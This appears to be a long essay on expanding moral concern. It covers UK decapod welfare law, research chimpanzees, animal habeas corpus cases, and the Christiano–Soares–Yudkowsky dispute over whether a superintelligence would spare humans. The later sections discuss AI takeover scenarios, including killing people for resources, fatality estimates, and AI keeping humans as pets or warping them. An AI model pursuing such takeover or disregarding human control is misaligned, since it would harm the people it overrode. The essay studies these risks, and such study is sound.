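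Birch and colleagues had also wanted decapods and cephalopods to count as animals under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which makes it a crime to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering. In an opinion for the sentience committee, Meredith and Hawkins (2026) note that the 2006 Act still excludes both groups, and that the law on experiments still excludes decapods. A scientist therefore needs a licence for a painful procedure on an octopus but not for one on a lobster. In *Animal Experiments*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Jones (2026) promises only a "phased approach" to protecting decapods used in science.

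### Boiling lobsters alive

An older rule may protect lobsters more than the 2022 Act does. Regulations on killing animals in England and Wales forbid anyone to cause "avoidable pain, distress or suffering", and a schedule extends this to invertebrates. Whether the rule forbids boiling a lobster alive depends on whether lobsters can suffer and whether cooks have a better method. Parliament has accepted that lobsters can suffer. A lobster can take more than two minutes to die in boiling water, whereas a trained person can split it lengthwise in ten seconds. UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) describes a letter in which the Animal Law Foundation, a British charity, argued on these grounds that live boiling is already illegal in Wales.

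Others have been less certain whether the killing regulations cover decapods. Meredith and Hawkins contradict themselves, since their text leaves decapods out but their table lists invertebrates among the animals covered. The Shellfish Association of Great Britain's *Crustacean welfare statement* (2026) accepts that the regulations seem to apply, but adds that the government has never explained what they require in practice.

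In December 2025, Defra's *Animal welfare strategy for England* (2025) promised guidance on how to kill decapods, including a statement that live boiling is not acceptable. Defra was promising to explain an existing rule, although the press took this as a new ban, as in Semafor's *England will ban boiling lobsters alive* (2025). In a written answer on 31 March 2026, *Cephalopods and Shellfish*, the minister Angela Eagle (2026) described the guidance as "under development". The review had also recommended a ban on selling live crabs and lobsters to untrained people, but Eagle (2025) told Parliament in *Shellfish* that the government had no plans to stop live sales to the public.

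The Welsh Government has since told campaigners that it does not consider boiling animals alive acceptable either, as Neve reports in *Welsh Government considers legislation to prevent lobsters being boiled alive*. It is working on guidance with the other British governments, and an expert committee is reviewing how the trade treats decapods. Hedges, a member of the Welsh parliament, writes in *The Welsh Government says boiling lobsters alive is wrong* that restaurants in Wales still drop conscious lobsters into boiling water, and worries that waiting for guidance has become a reason to delay.

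### How much evidence is enough

Nobody can prove that a prawn feels pain, so a government that waited for proof would in practice treat prawns as if they felt none. Birch and colleagues reject that policy because animals could suffer severely if it is mistaken. They also reject assuming that animals are sentient when careful, repeated studies have found no convincing signs of it.

Jeff Sebo sets a lower threshold in *The Moral Circle* (2025). He argues that people should give a being's interests at least some weight if, given the best information available, it has a realistic chance of mattering morally. The reasoning is similar to the case against drunk driving, which is wrong because of the risk, even when nobody gets hurt. In an earlier paper, Sebo and Robert Long proposed that a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough. Sebo thinks many insects qualify and some AI systems soon may.

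People can give some moral weight to an animal that might feel pain without giving it full weight. Someone who thinks a prawn has a one in ten chance of feeling pain could count a thousand prawns as equal to a hundred that certainly feel it. A cook who is just as doubtful about lobsters still has a good reason to split one before boiling it, since this takes ten seconds and might prevent two minutes of severe pain.

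The same arithmetic is harder to accept for very large numbers. If each insect has a one in a thousand chance of being sentient, a billion insects would count as much as a million animals that certainly feel, and farmers kill far more insects than that. Sebo is willing to accept that humans may not always come first, though he thinks people may look after themselves to some extent, partly because they could not otherwise help anyone else. Birch avoids the multiplication in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He argues that once the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility, a society should take proportionate precautions, and panels of ordinary citizens should decide what is proportionate. His approach makes extreme conclusions less likely, but most citizens on a panel about prawns would have an interest in the outcome because they eat prawns.

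### Chimpanzees leave the laboratory

In December 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government, concluded that most biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary. Its task was to judge scientific need, but it added that chimpanzees' closeness to humans, which had made them useful to researchers, also meant that using them required a stronger justification. Francis Collins, then head of the National Institutes of Health, accepted the advice and said that chimpanzees were our closest relatives and deserved special consideration and respect.

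In 2013 the agency decided to retire most of its chimpanzees and keep a reserve of up to 50. Two years later the government classed captive chimpanzees as endangered, like wild ones, so researchers needed a permit for harmful experiments. The agency gave up its reserve in November 2015. It had received only one request to use those animals, and the researchers had withdrawn it.

Officials gave likeness to humans as a reason, and there is no reason to doubt their sincerity. But chimpanzees were just as closely related to us in the 1980s, when the same agency paid to breed them for AIDS research. By 2011 they had proved a poor model for that disease, and scientists had other methods for most purposes. Likeness seems to have protected chimpanzees once researchers had little need for them. American laboratories still use tens of thousands of monkeys a year, and the main federal animal welfare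 law does not cover rats and mice bred for research, although rats will free trapped companions.

### Persons and things

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group founded by the lawyer Steven Wise, has tried to win rights for animals in court. Since 2013 it has petitioned for writs of habeas corpus, which are court orders requiring a jailer to justify holding a prisoner. It chose to represent chimpanzees and elephants because scientists have good evidence that these animals remember, plan and direct their own lives, and it submitted statements from experts such as Jane Goodall.

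Its first client was Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owner kept him in a cage in upstate New York. An appeal court rejected his case in 2014, reasoning that legal rights come with duties and that nobody can hold a chimpanzee to a duty. Elizabeth Anderson and David Gauthier make similar arguments from reciprocity. The obvious objection is that babies have rights but no duties. In 2017 a second appeal court took a kind-based view, answering that babies and people in comas "are still human beings, members of the human community".

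A group of philosophers including Sebo criticised both answers in a brief the following year. They argued that a chimpanzee raised among people may already belong to a "community" if the word means a web of relationships. If it means the species, they said, the court had relied on a biological category without explaining why it should matter. New York's highest court declined to hear the case. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with that decision but wrote separately that, whether or not a chimpanzee is a person, "there is no doubt that it is not merely a thing".

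The same court did hear the case of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. In a study published in 2006, she had repeatedly touched a mark on her head that she could see only in a mirror, which many scientists take as a sign of self-awareness. The court ruled against her in June 2022, five to two. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve compassion, but held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings. She feared that a ruling for Happy would destabilise society by calling pet ownership, farming and medical research into question, and thought any such change should come from the legislature. She also noted that the petitioners wanted to move Happy to a sanctuary, which would still confine her. Judge Rowan Wilson, one of the dissenters, replied that courts had once used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property.

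In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court unanimously rejected a petition on behalf of five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. The judges said the outcome depended on whether an elephant is a person under the state's law, not on their regard for "these majestic animals". A Michigan appeals court rejected a similar claim on behalf of seven chimpanzees later that year.

More evidence about elephants would not have changed these decisions, because the judges did not treat mental capacity as the test. They also had to consider the consequences of granting a right to liberty, which is meant to override competing interests. If an elephant were freed because of her mind, the same principle might later apply to a pig. By contrast, a minister's duty to lobsters is only to consider their welfare, so recognising all 15,000 or so species of decapod commits the government to little.

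Courts elsewhere have gone further. In 2016 a judge in Argentina granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee living alone in a zoo in Mendoza, and she moved to a sanctuary in Brazil. In 2022 Ecuador's constitutional court held that individual wild animals can have rights, because the country's constitution gives rights to nature. Neither ruling required anyone to stop farming animals.

### The expanding circle

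These changes seem to continue a pattern that the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky described in *History of European Morals* (1869). He wrote that concern begins with the family and spreads to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, until "its influence is felt in the dealings of man with the animal world". Charles Darwin gave a similar account in *The Descent of Man* (1871), arguing that sympathy grew as small tribes joined into larger communities and that kindness to animals was among the latest moral habits people had acquired.

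In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer proposed a mechanism for the trend that Lecky and Darwin described, arguing that reasoning pushes concern outward. Evolution gave people sympathy for relatives and for those who return favours. Once they could talk, they had to justify their conduct to the rest of their group. A man who wants a larger share of the meat needs a reason that others could accept from a neutral standpoint, because everyone else can also say they want more. After learning to see himself as one person among many, he can also see his group as one among many, and he will struggle to explain why its interests should count for more. The same question then arises about species. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because those who step on may end up further along than they planned.

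The argument about boiling lobsters fits Singer's account well. People had already accepted a rule against avoidable suffering, and when scientists found evidence that lobsters suffer, consistency led people to extend the rule to them. Sympathy probably wasn't the reason, since people feel less empathy for animals as distant from us as lobsters. But the New York judges also reasoned, and they stopped at the human species. Singer can reply that they reasoned badly. That would defend the claim that concern ought to extend further, but concede that capable people trained in argument do not always extend it.

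### Circles that narrow

The pseudonymous American essayist Gwern Branwen objects that the thesis is based only on cases where moral concern has expanded. In "The Narrowing Circle", he lists beings and things that people used to treat with great moral seriousness and now mostly do not, such as gods, spirits, dead ancestors and their graves. An ancient household might feed its dead before feeding itself. Gwern argues that modern writers leave these cases out because they do not believe in gods or ghosts, and so they see steady progress where moral concern has both expanded and contracted.

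People who stop sacrificing to Apollo have changed their minds about what exists, not about who deserves concern, so they haven't narrowed their moral circle. The same reasoning weakens some of the evidence for expansion. Parliament added lobsters to the Act after reading a report on whether they feel, which may have changed its beliefs about lobsters but not its rule for who deserves concern. The end of slavery is better evidence of expansion, since slaveholders could hardly have doubted that the people they whipped felt pain. Some of Gwern's other examples of narrowing, such as fetuses and prisoners, are also harder to dismiss, because nobody doubts that they exist.

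Concern does not always spread in Lecky's order either. In 1933 Nazi Germany passed one of the strictest animal protection laws of its time and began to strip Jews of their rights. A single circle of concern that takes in all of humanity before it reaches animals cannot represent both.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell explain such reversals better in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that humans evolved to adjust their moral concern to circumstances. People become hostile to outsiders who seem to bring disease, violence or competition for scarce goods, and can include more of them when life is safe and prosperous. Leaders can also provoke this hostility by inventing a threat, as when propaganda compares a minority to vermin. On this theory, past expansion does not guarantee more, because a war or an economic collapse could undo it. Buchanan and Powell designed the theory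 mainly for relations between human groups. It explains less well why rich and peaceful countries, which have the best conditions for inclusion, also eat the most meat.

The growth of farming is the most serious problem for an optimistic reading. In 1822 Parliament passed what Defra proudly calls the world's first known animal welfare law, which protected cattle, horses and sheep. Chickens now have legal protection in Britain too, but farmers there raise and slaughter about 1.1 billion of them a year for meat. Lecky's circle shows which kinds of animal the law has begun to protect, but not how many individuals suffer or how easily other interests outweigh theirs. Chickens have gained a great deal in legal coverage since 1822, but they may well have lost on the other two measures, because the industry that raises them in such numbers hardly existed then.

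## The dispute over whether a superintelligence would spare people

Some people who study AI fear that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, would treat humans the way humans treat other animals. Farmers kill tens of billions of chickens a year without hating them, and a superintelligence might be just as indifferent to people. Others find hope in the same comparison, because humans also run sanctuaries for chimpanzees and have begun to write laws to protect lobsters.

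### What the comparison with animals can support

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, fears that a superintelligence might not spare people. He points out that people are far more closely related to cows than to any AI, and that they would not want AI to treat them as they treat cows. He expects AI systems to cooperate with people only while people have something to offer. After that, people would be in the position of ravens, with which humans rarely cooperate, or of Hume's powerless creatures.

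*Are We Their Chimps?* argues instead that a superintelligence that had learned from a large body of human knowledge would protect people, because it would see them as its precursors and identify with them as people identify with chimpanzees. A critic replied that chimpanzees do not have many rights. The author cited the primatologist Jane Goodall as a capable mind that worked tirelessly for them. The critic answered that top mathematicians do not reliably become conservationists, so Goodall's intelligence was probably not the reason for her work. The author then suggested that people neglect chimpanzees because human attention is limited, and that a superintelligence would not have this limit. Limited attention may explain some neglect of chimpanzees, but it does not fully explain how people treat the pigs they eat.

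Both inferences assume that whatever explains human conduct would also be present in an AI. People kill cattle mainly to eat them, and an AI need not eat. For the fearful inference to work, the AI must want something else that people are using or could threaten. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that warns of extinction from AI, has suggested that an AI could burn living things for energy or collect the sunlight that now reaches Earth, and that people who have built one superintelligence might build another that competes with it. Past usefulness would not protect people either. Soares notes that the number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and that horses remain because some people like them.

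The hopeful inference depends on an AI having some source for that sort of liking. In mammals, care for others may well have begun with care for the young, and an AI has no such ancestry. But it also has no ancestors who fought rival bands for food, so it may lack the evolved hostility to outsiders that makes human kindness unreliable. Engineers also choose how to train an AI and can test the result, whereas chimpanzees had no say in what humans came to value. This helps people only if the engineers know how to make an AI care, which is a large part of the dispute.

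### A trillionth of an AI's resources

In his 2023 essay "Cosmopolitan values don't come free", Soares answered people who think it narrow-minded to want human values to shape the future, and who would be content to let AI decide. He argued that the wish for all sorts of beings to flourish is itself a human value, and that an AI would not have it automatically. Paul Christiano, who had earlier led research at OpenAI on making AI do what people want, did not dispute this. Although he thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, he objected to a stronger claim that he saw behind the essay, that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all for their atoms.

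Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring about whatever weak agents exist, where a weak agent has preferences but can't make a stronger agent respect them. He measured kindness by the share of its resources that an agent would use to help weak agents get what they want. He argued that humans would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to this. They care a little about what a cow itself wants, and not only about how cows look in a field. They kill cows for other goals, but would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain. An AI with the resources of many stars could give people a decent life with a trillionth of them, so it would need a million times less kindness than humans have. Christiano thought that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, were about 90% sure that an AI would fall short even of that.

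Christiano thought the human example should make them less confident, because humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they turned out to be kind enough. A sceptic might say that every species expects to find its own quirks elsewhere, and that people single out kindness only because they happen to have it. Christiano replied that this would be a fair objection to predicting that AI will love art, since people only ask about art because they happen to love it. But he argued that any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI will be kind, whatever its own members are like.

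Christiano also argued that a messy mind has more chances to include some kindness. Human preferences are messy, varying between people and within each person. Suppose an AI's preferences had a thousand independent parts, each with one chance in a thousand of being kind. The chance that at least one part would be kind is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the parts were all kind or all unkind together, the chance would be 0.1%. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, though parts of a mind shaped by the same training are unlikely to be fully independent.

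### Whether human kindness was an accident

Yudkowsky answered with a list of accidents that he thinks made humans kind. In Christiano's summary, early humans needed to trade favours but were not clever enough to track favours and kinship exactly, so they developed looser feelings of friendship. The people nearby were usually allies. People understood others by imagining themselves in their place. Religion and a belief in objective morality arose for unrelated reasons. Evolution changed people little once they were clever enough to calculate when kindness benefited them. Other species would have had different accidents, so Yudkowsky gives evolved aliens something like a 5% chance of being kind, and AI almost none.

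*Niceness is unnatural* adds that human empathy seems to depend on quirks of the human brain, and that there were other ways to get the benefits kindness gave our ancestors. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of hypothetical aliens who form alliances only on the basis of shared genes or explicit agreements, and who never develop a feeling of kinship that could extend to anyone else.

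Christiano found the list unconvincing because nothing in it shows that humans were unusually lucky. Suppose there are ten such influences, and a mind has an even chance of each. Only about one mind in a thousand would be kind if kindness required all ten, but all except about one in a thousand would be at least a little kind if any one influence were enough. Christiano thinks any one of Yudkowsky's influences could be enough, since each seems to make people somewhat kinder by itself. That is plausible for very small amounts of kindness. The even chance is harder to justify, because some of the influences, such as needing favours from neighbours of about equal strength, may not apply to a superintelligence.

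An AI's training could also push it towards kindness, because developers teach it to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and then reward it for behaviour that people like. Yudkowsky expects this training to misfire as evolution did. Evolution favoured people who ate well and had children, but it produced people who love ice cream and use condoms. Christiano replied that, by Yudkowsky's own account, evolution left humans with a kindness that persists in modern conditions, even though its influences were no stronger than those in an AI's training. He thought it arbitrary to assume that only the AI's kindness would fail to last.

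Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution mostly finished shaping people while they were still rather stupid, whereas developers continue to train an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness were often a handicap in that training, the AI would eventually lose it. Whether it would be a handicap depends on the tasks developers choose and what they reward.

### Caring in the wrong way

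Soares accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on people in precisely the right way, they might well have an enjoyable future. But "caring about preferences" can mean many things, and he thinks most of them would be bad for us. An AI might grant every wish, in which case only people who wished very carefully would survive. It would also have to decide whether to satisfy a baby's present desires or let the baby grow into someone with different ones. Soares thinks a good outcome requires something like working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which Yudkowsky calls their extrapolated volition.

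Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He wrote that he might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same money could help fish develop until they learned the meaning of friendship. He guessed that people who met a young alien civilisation would likewise teach it friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. If so, humans care about other beings but also want to improve them, and an AI that wanted to improve humans might do so by standards they would hate.

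Christiano thought this was misleading about which targets are narrow. Someone who tries to help a creature and finds that it strongly dislikes the help will normally try something else. Soares replied that the danger was subtler, because the creatures might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have refused to go at the start. Teenagers able to commit themselves permanently to their current philosophy could ruin their lives this way. Another participant asked why a helper who feared doing harm would not just leave the creatures alone.

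Oliver Habryka, who also took part, made a more radical objection. He thinks people who reflected for long enough would stop giving special weight to beings that already exist and would prefer to create better ones. Christiano does not believe that most people would discard nearly all of their kindness in this way. One commenter gave an example closer to Habryka's view, in which concern for an animal's suffering does not include a wish for its kind to continue. He loathes factory farming and would spend a large part of his money to end it, but he would not mind a future without any chickens.

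In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an AI gives a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources to "free people getting what they want". It might still move every human mind into a simulation, where the first people to master the controls would become permanent dictators. It might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Its other preferences might also lead it to alter the humans it was fond of, just as people who love nature might remove the parasites that eat their hosts alive. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these scenarios as illustrations rather than predictions, and expect that no AI would care about people even this much.

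Their examples cast more doubt on a good future than on survival, since people are still alive in many of them. An AI that cared at all about human preferences would have little trouble discovering that most people very much want not to die. Soares partly conceded the point in 2023, saying the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them. He put the chance of this at one in a thousand or more.

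People might not welcome survival on those terms. The computer scientist Wei Dai asked why an AI that was slightly kind could not also take slight pleasure in its enemies' suffering, or in power over others. Christiano agreed that an AI's wishes for people could conflict with their own. He was disputing only the claim that it would have no such wishes. His argument is therefore a reason to think people are more likely to survive an AI takeover, but it doesn't show that they would be glad to have survived.

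### Checking the millionth

Christiano gave no figures for the millionth, but it can be checked roughly. The World Bank puts world output in 2019 at about $88 trillion, a millionth of which is about $88 million. *Financing Nature*, a 2020 report by the Paulson Institute, The Nature Conservancy and Cornell University, estimated world spending in 2019 on protecting species and habitats, and government subsidies for farming, fishing and forestry that damage them. The other amounts in the table are approximate and come from different recent years, so only their rough size matters.

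| Yearly amount | Dollars | Millionths of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the RSPCA, an animal charity in England and Wales | About 190 million | 2 |
| American public spending on threatened species | 1.2 billion | 14 |
| Protection of species and habitats worldwide | 124 to 143 billion | 1,400 to 1,600 |
| Subsidies that damage nature | 274 to 542 billion | 3,100 to 6,200 |
| Value of the world's livestock production | Over 1 trillion | Over 11,000 |

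Conservation spending is a poor measure of kindness, as the money spent on American salmon showed. The RSPCA is better evidence, since most of its work helps individual animals that cannot repay it. It alone spends more than a millionth of world output, so humans give at least as much as Christiano estimated, and probably far more.

But his measure counts only help. One commenter objected that people spend much more on what he called "animal wrongs" than on animal rights, and the figures in the table support him. The livestock industry is worth roughly eight times as much as all conservation, and governments pay two to four times as much to damage nature as everyone together pays to protect it. If harm were subtracted from help, humanity's total would be well below zero. The help also doesn't go to the animals that people harm most. Panda reserves do nothing for pigs, and an AI that gave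 a millionth of its resources to weak agents might likewise spend it all on whales and none on humans.

Even weak concern, however, like Anna's for Ben in the harvest example, is enough when helping requires giving up very little, so subtracting harm from help does not settle what an AI would do. To spare cattle and chickens, people would have to give up or replace food worth more than a hundredth of everything they produce, and their concern is too weak for that. If sparing people would take only a billionth of what an AI has, an AI much less kind than humans might still do it.

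### What it would cost to spare people

Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's light. In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky compared asking a superintelligence to leave us that sunlight with asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire then worth about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he does not send $77 to everyone who wants it. Similarly, a superintelligence would give up very little by leaving us the sunlight, but it would do so only if it had some wish to. The example is not strong evidence that it would lack this wish, since many rich people give away much larger sums.

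Whether a trillionth of an AI's resources would be enough to keep people alive depends on how much the AI controls. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 1/450 of the light Earth now receives, and the planet would freeze if it got only that much. At that level, an AI might preserve people only as records of their brains to run later on a computer, which many would not count as survival. Christiano thought that at a billionth nobody would have to die. If the AI controlled all of the galaxy's roughly hundred billion stars, even a trillionth of their light would be some 200 million times what Earth needs.

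However, an AI would have to spare people before it reached those stars, when Earth was most of what it had. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase its eventual resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, and that keeping the planet habitable would delay its growth by closer to a month than a year. An AI without rivals could accept such a delay. If several AI systems were competing, a month might decide which of them won, so the winner might be one that had not waited. Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AI systems for similar reasons. Christiano's reply that natural selection hardly acts on such a small disadvantage is convincing for the long run but less so for that initial delay.

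Besides the danger from delay, people could die in a war over the takeover or from the heat and pollution of very rapid industrial growth. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) concludes that a takeover would kill a large fraction of people but would probably not cause literal extinction. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. He also thinks that whether the expected share of deaths is 25% or 90% should not much change what people do now. That seems right for someone deciding whether to prevent a takeover, because either figure would make it one of the worst events in history.

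### Whether reasoning would be enough

An AI with no built-in kindness might still spare people if reasoning alone led it to see that killing them was wrong. On Kant's view, a rational AI, like Williams's visitors, would have to treat people as ends in themselves. Kant's modern followers might hope that a superintelligence, because it reasoned better than any human, would also be better at morality.

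The orthogonality thesis contradicts this hope. It holds that a mind of almost any intelligence could pursue almost any final goal. When Yudkowsky put the thesis to the economist Bryan Caplan, he included the claim that moral internalism is false. Moral internalism is the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without having some motive to avoid it. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the statement too full of jargon to judge. A con man is a simple example of the idea, since he may understand very well why fraud is wrong and use that understanding to look honest.

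The thesis concerns only what is possible. It implies that people can't rely on intelligence to make an AI kind, but it gives no reason to expect that the AI they actually build will be unkind, which depends on how they train it. To show that an unkind AI is likely, Yudkowsky and Soares need their further arguments about narrow targets and accidents of evolution, which are much more open to dispute.

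For reason to protect people, Hendrycks argues, there would also have to be moral truths that reasoning can discover, those truths would have to be good for humans, and an AI that knew them would have to act on them. He considers each condition uncertain. A utilitarian AI might replace humans with digital minds that produce more pleasure from the same space and energy. A Kantian AI would not kill people or lie to them, but it would have few duties to help them, so they might live badly in a world designed by and for AI. An AI that chose rules from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance might still leave people out, since humans who try the same exercise rarely consider that they could turn out to be other animals, such as cows.

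People who care about animals but still eat meat cast most doubt on the last of Hendrycks's conditions. An AI might act on its moral views more consistently, because it could lack the appetites that compete with people's. But it would have other goals, and nobody can say in advance how often those would override its moral views.

### Gratitude to the makers

One argument that a superintelligence would spare people is that it might feel it owed them something for making it, as a child might feel toward its parents. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?* that almost all birds and mammals care for their young, but grown offspring care for their parents in only a few species. They trace the human habit to long childhoods, life in large groups and the help that grandparents gave in raising children, none of which is likely to be true of an AI. They add that a distorted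 version of gratitude could be worse than none, for example if the AI kept its makers alive against their will.

Kinship would not lead AI systems to spare people either. In biology, a gene for helping relatives spreads if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely the two are related, is greater than what the helper loses. Hendrycks states this rule backwards, but he is right that it gives AI systems no reason to help people, because the two share no genes and the benefit is therefore multiplied by zero. He expects that if anything like kin selection acted on AI systems, it would lead them to favour one another.

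People can feel grateful to strangers as well as to parents, so the case for gratitude doesn't rest only on the comparison with parents. But gratitude usually depends on what the other person meant to do and how well they did it. One critic, replying to *Are We Their Chimps?*, said that if he found proof of a creator, he would call Him incompetent and try to replace Him with something better for humanity. An AI built to sell advertising might feel similarly about its makers.

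### Good treatment in the hope of the same

A superintelligence might expect that something more powerful will one day replace it. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests that it would then have a reason to treat people well, because it could hope that its successor would treat it the same way. He calls this "recurprocity", combining recursion and reciprocity. Unlike ordinary reciprocity, it does not require people to be able to do anything for the AI, since the return would come from a successor that does not exist yet.

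Van Belle proposes eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might follow and states his confidence in each. He has high confidence in this one, and low confidence that beings with greater sentience are more moral or that an AI would favour its makers. But he also has high confidence that an AI would put its own needs before those of humans, which he compares to speciesism. He admits that no empirical evidence supports any of the principles.

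On this argument, sparing people is a kind of insurance for an AI. If sparing them used a billionth of the AI's resources, even a slight improvement in its own chance of being spared would make that worthwhile. But this works only if the AI's successor knows how the AI treated people and cares enough about matching that treatment to be influenced by it. An AI might also prefer to design its successor itself, or keep improving itself so that nothing ever replaced it.

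People who think that AI may soon surpass them are already in the position Van Belle describes. By his reasoning, they should now be treating animals better in the hope that AI will treat humans well. A few writers have made this argument, but it has had no visible effect on what most people eat. An AI that thought further ahead than people do might take the idea more seriously, though that is a guess about its character that the argument does not establish.

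### Ants with human servants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer explores what it would look like if people succeeded in making a superintelligence serve them. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve ants, and tells the story through short memoirs by the humans.

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ant colony and spear anteaters. Ants have no concept of disease, so the humans never study it, and the colonies collapse when an infection strikes. In the second, the humans are free to make their own plans but get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on vast farms, release them beside the ants and kill them immediately, usually in time to protect the ants. The ants could neither have foreseen this nor understood it afterwards. In a later memoir, humans may only give information, and they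 can tell ants where food and predators are but cannot explain infection to them.

The last two memoirs are more ambitious. In one, humans leave every anthill as it is and fill the galaxy with scientists working to protect it. In the other, a council decides what ants would want if they understood what humans do, and concludes that some of them should travel at close to the speed of light. The council's method is very similar to the extrapolated volition that Soares thinks a good outcome requires. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand space travel would no longer be much like an ant.

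Unlike ants, people can talk to an AI. Christiano is confident that a kind AI would ask people what they wanted and stop if they objected, but that depends on people being able to understand the question. Conitzer considers whether people could, with help, understand anything important that a superintelligence did, but he sees no reason to be confident that they could. Even so, people do not need to understand every option to refuse some of them. They could still insist on staying alive and being left alone, though they would lose much of what the AI could have done for them.

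### Living under a kind master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said of a future in which computers had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The philosopher Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people should not want this, however well the AI treated them. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices without having to take account of their interests. A kind slaveholder may never use that power, but the slave still does as he likes only because the master lets him, as does a pet dog that is allowed to roam the house.

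Governments also interfere in people's lives, but Pettit holds that people can still be free if they can challenge what the government does and remove it if it will not listen. An AI might consult people about everything and follow their wishes, but they could not remove it if it stopped doing so. They would have reason to flatter it, as employees flatter a boss who can dismiss them at will. Pettit's sign of a free society is that citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow doubts that people could ever have such a relationship with a superintelligence.

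Engineers might try to make the AI incapable of wanting to harm people. Sparrow doubts that they could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also points out that if engineers permanently fixed the AI's idea of human interests, people would have no remedy when their own idea of those interests changed. Even a guarantee that the AI would never harm people would not satisfy him as long as it had the power to do so.

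Sparrow's argument shows that an AI's kindness would not make people free, but it doesn't show that freedom matters more than everything a kind AI could provide. Someone dying of a disease that only the AI could cure might gladly accept it as a master. Sparrow allows that people might sometimes have reason enough to agree to become an AI's pets, but he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. If there is a real risk that research will produce a superintelligence, he would rather stop the research than try to make the AI friendly.

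## Language models and concern for animals

Some AI developers hope to build advanced AI that cares about others from the start. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that companies should aspire to build an AI that cares about all sentient life. He thought this might be easier than building one that cares about humans alone. Researchers can't test the idea on a superintelligence, but they can examine how language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, treat animals. Animals make a good test because, like Hume's creatures, they can neither reward nor punish a model.

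### One circuit for oneself and others

Sutskever argues that a mind can predict what others will do more efficiently by modelling them with the circuits it already uses to model itself. He thinks human empathy emerges from this, including empathy for animals, though he grants that some would call people's empathy for animals too small. He also expects an advanced AI to be sentient, so if it reused its model of itself in the same way, it should come to care about sentient beings in general, not only humans.

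As support he mentioned mirror neurons, nerve cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Researchers in Parma found them in macaques in the 1990s, and scientists have argued since about what they do. The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok, in *The Myth of Mirror Neurons* (2014), disputes that people need them to understand actions. Even if he is wrong, a cell's response to the sight of someone's action is far from concern for that individual.

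A more basic objection is that an agent can predict a feeling without caring about it. For example, a poker player who senses her opponent's fear may raise the stakes. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* suggests how prediction could lead to concern. A brain learns to estimate how good or bad a situation will be for it. Suppose it has learned to value "my hand is burning" at −10 and represents "her hand is burning" similarly. It may then give her burn a negative value too, say −3. The agent would have a reason to prevent her burn, even though its reward depends only on what happens to itself.

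Further learning could remove the spillover. Each time she burns her hand and the agent is unharmed, its estimate of −3 is wrong and should move closer to zero. Yet most adults still wince when they see someone burned, even after decades of such corrections, so either the two representations overlap too much to separate or something else sustains human sympathy.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, distinguishes the parts of the brain that learn during a lifetime, such as the cortex, from parts whose workings are specified by genes, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genetically specified parts supply innate drives, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes thinks some of these drives underlie compassion, friendship and a sense of fairness, and also spite. Spite is a problem for Sutskever's argument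 because a spiteful person has to represent the victim's pain just as a kind person does, so something besides the representation must determine whether the pain is welcome.

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes calls the drive behind compassion "sympathy reward" and also links it to dehumanization. Someone who finds another's pain unpleasant can get relief by helping, or by no longer thinking of the sufferer as someone who feels. The students who lowered their opinion of a sheep's mind just before tasting lamb may have been getting relief in this second way.

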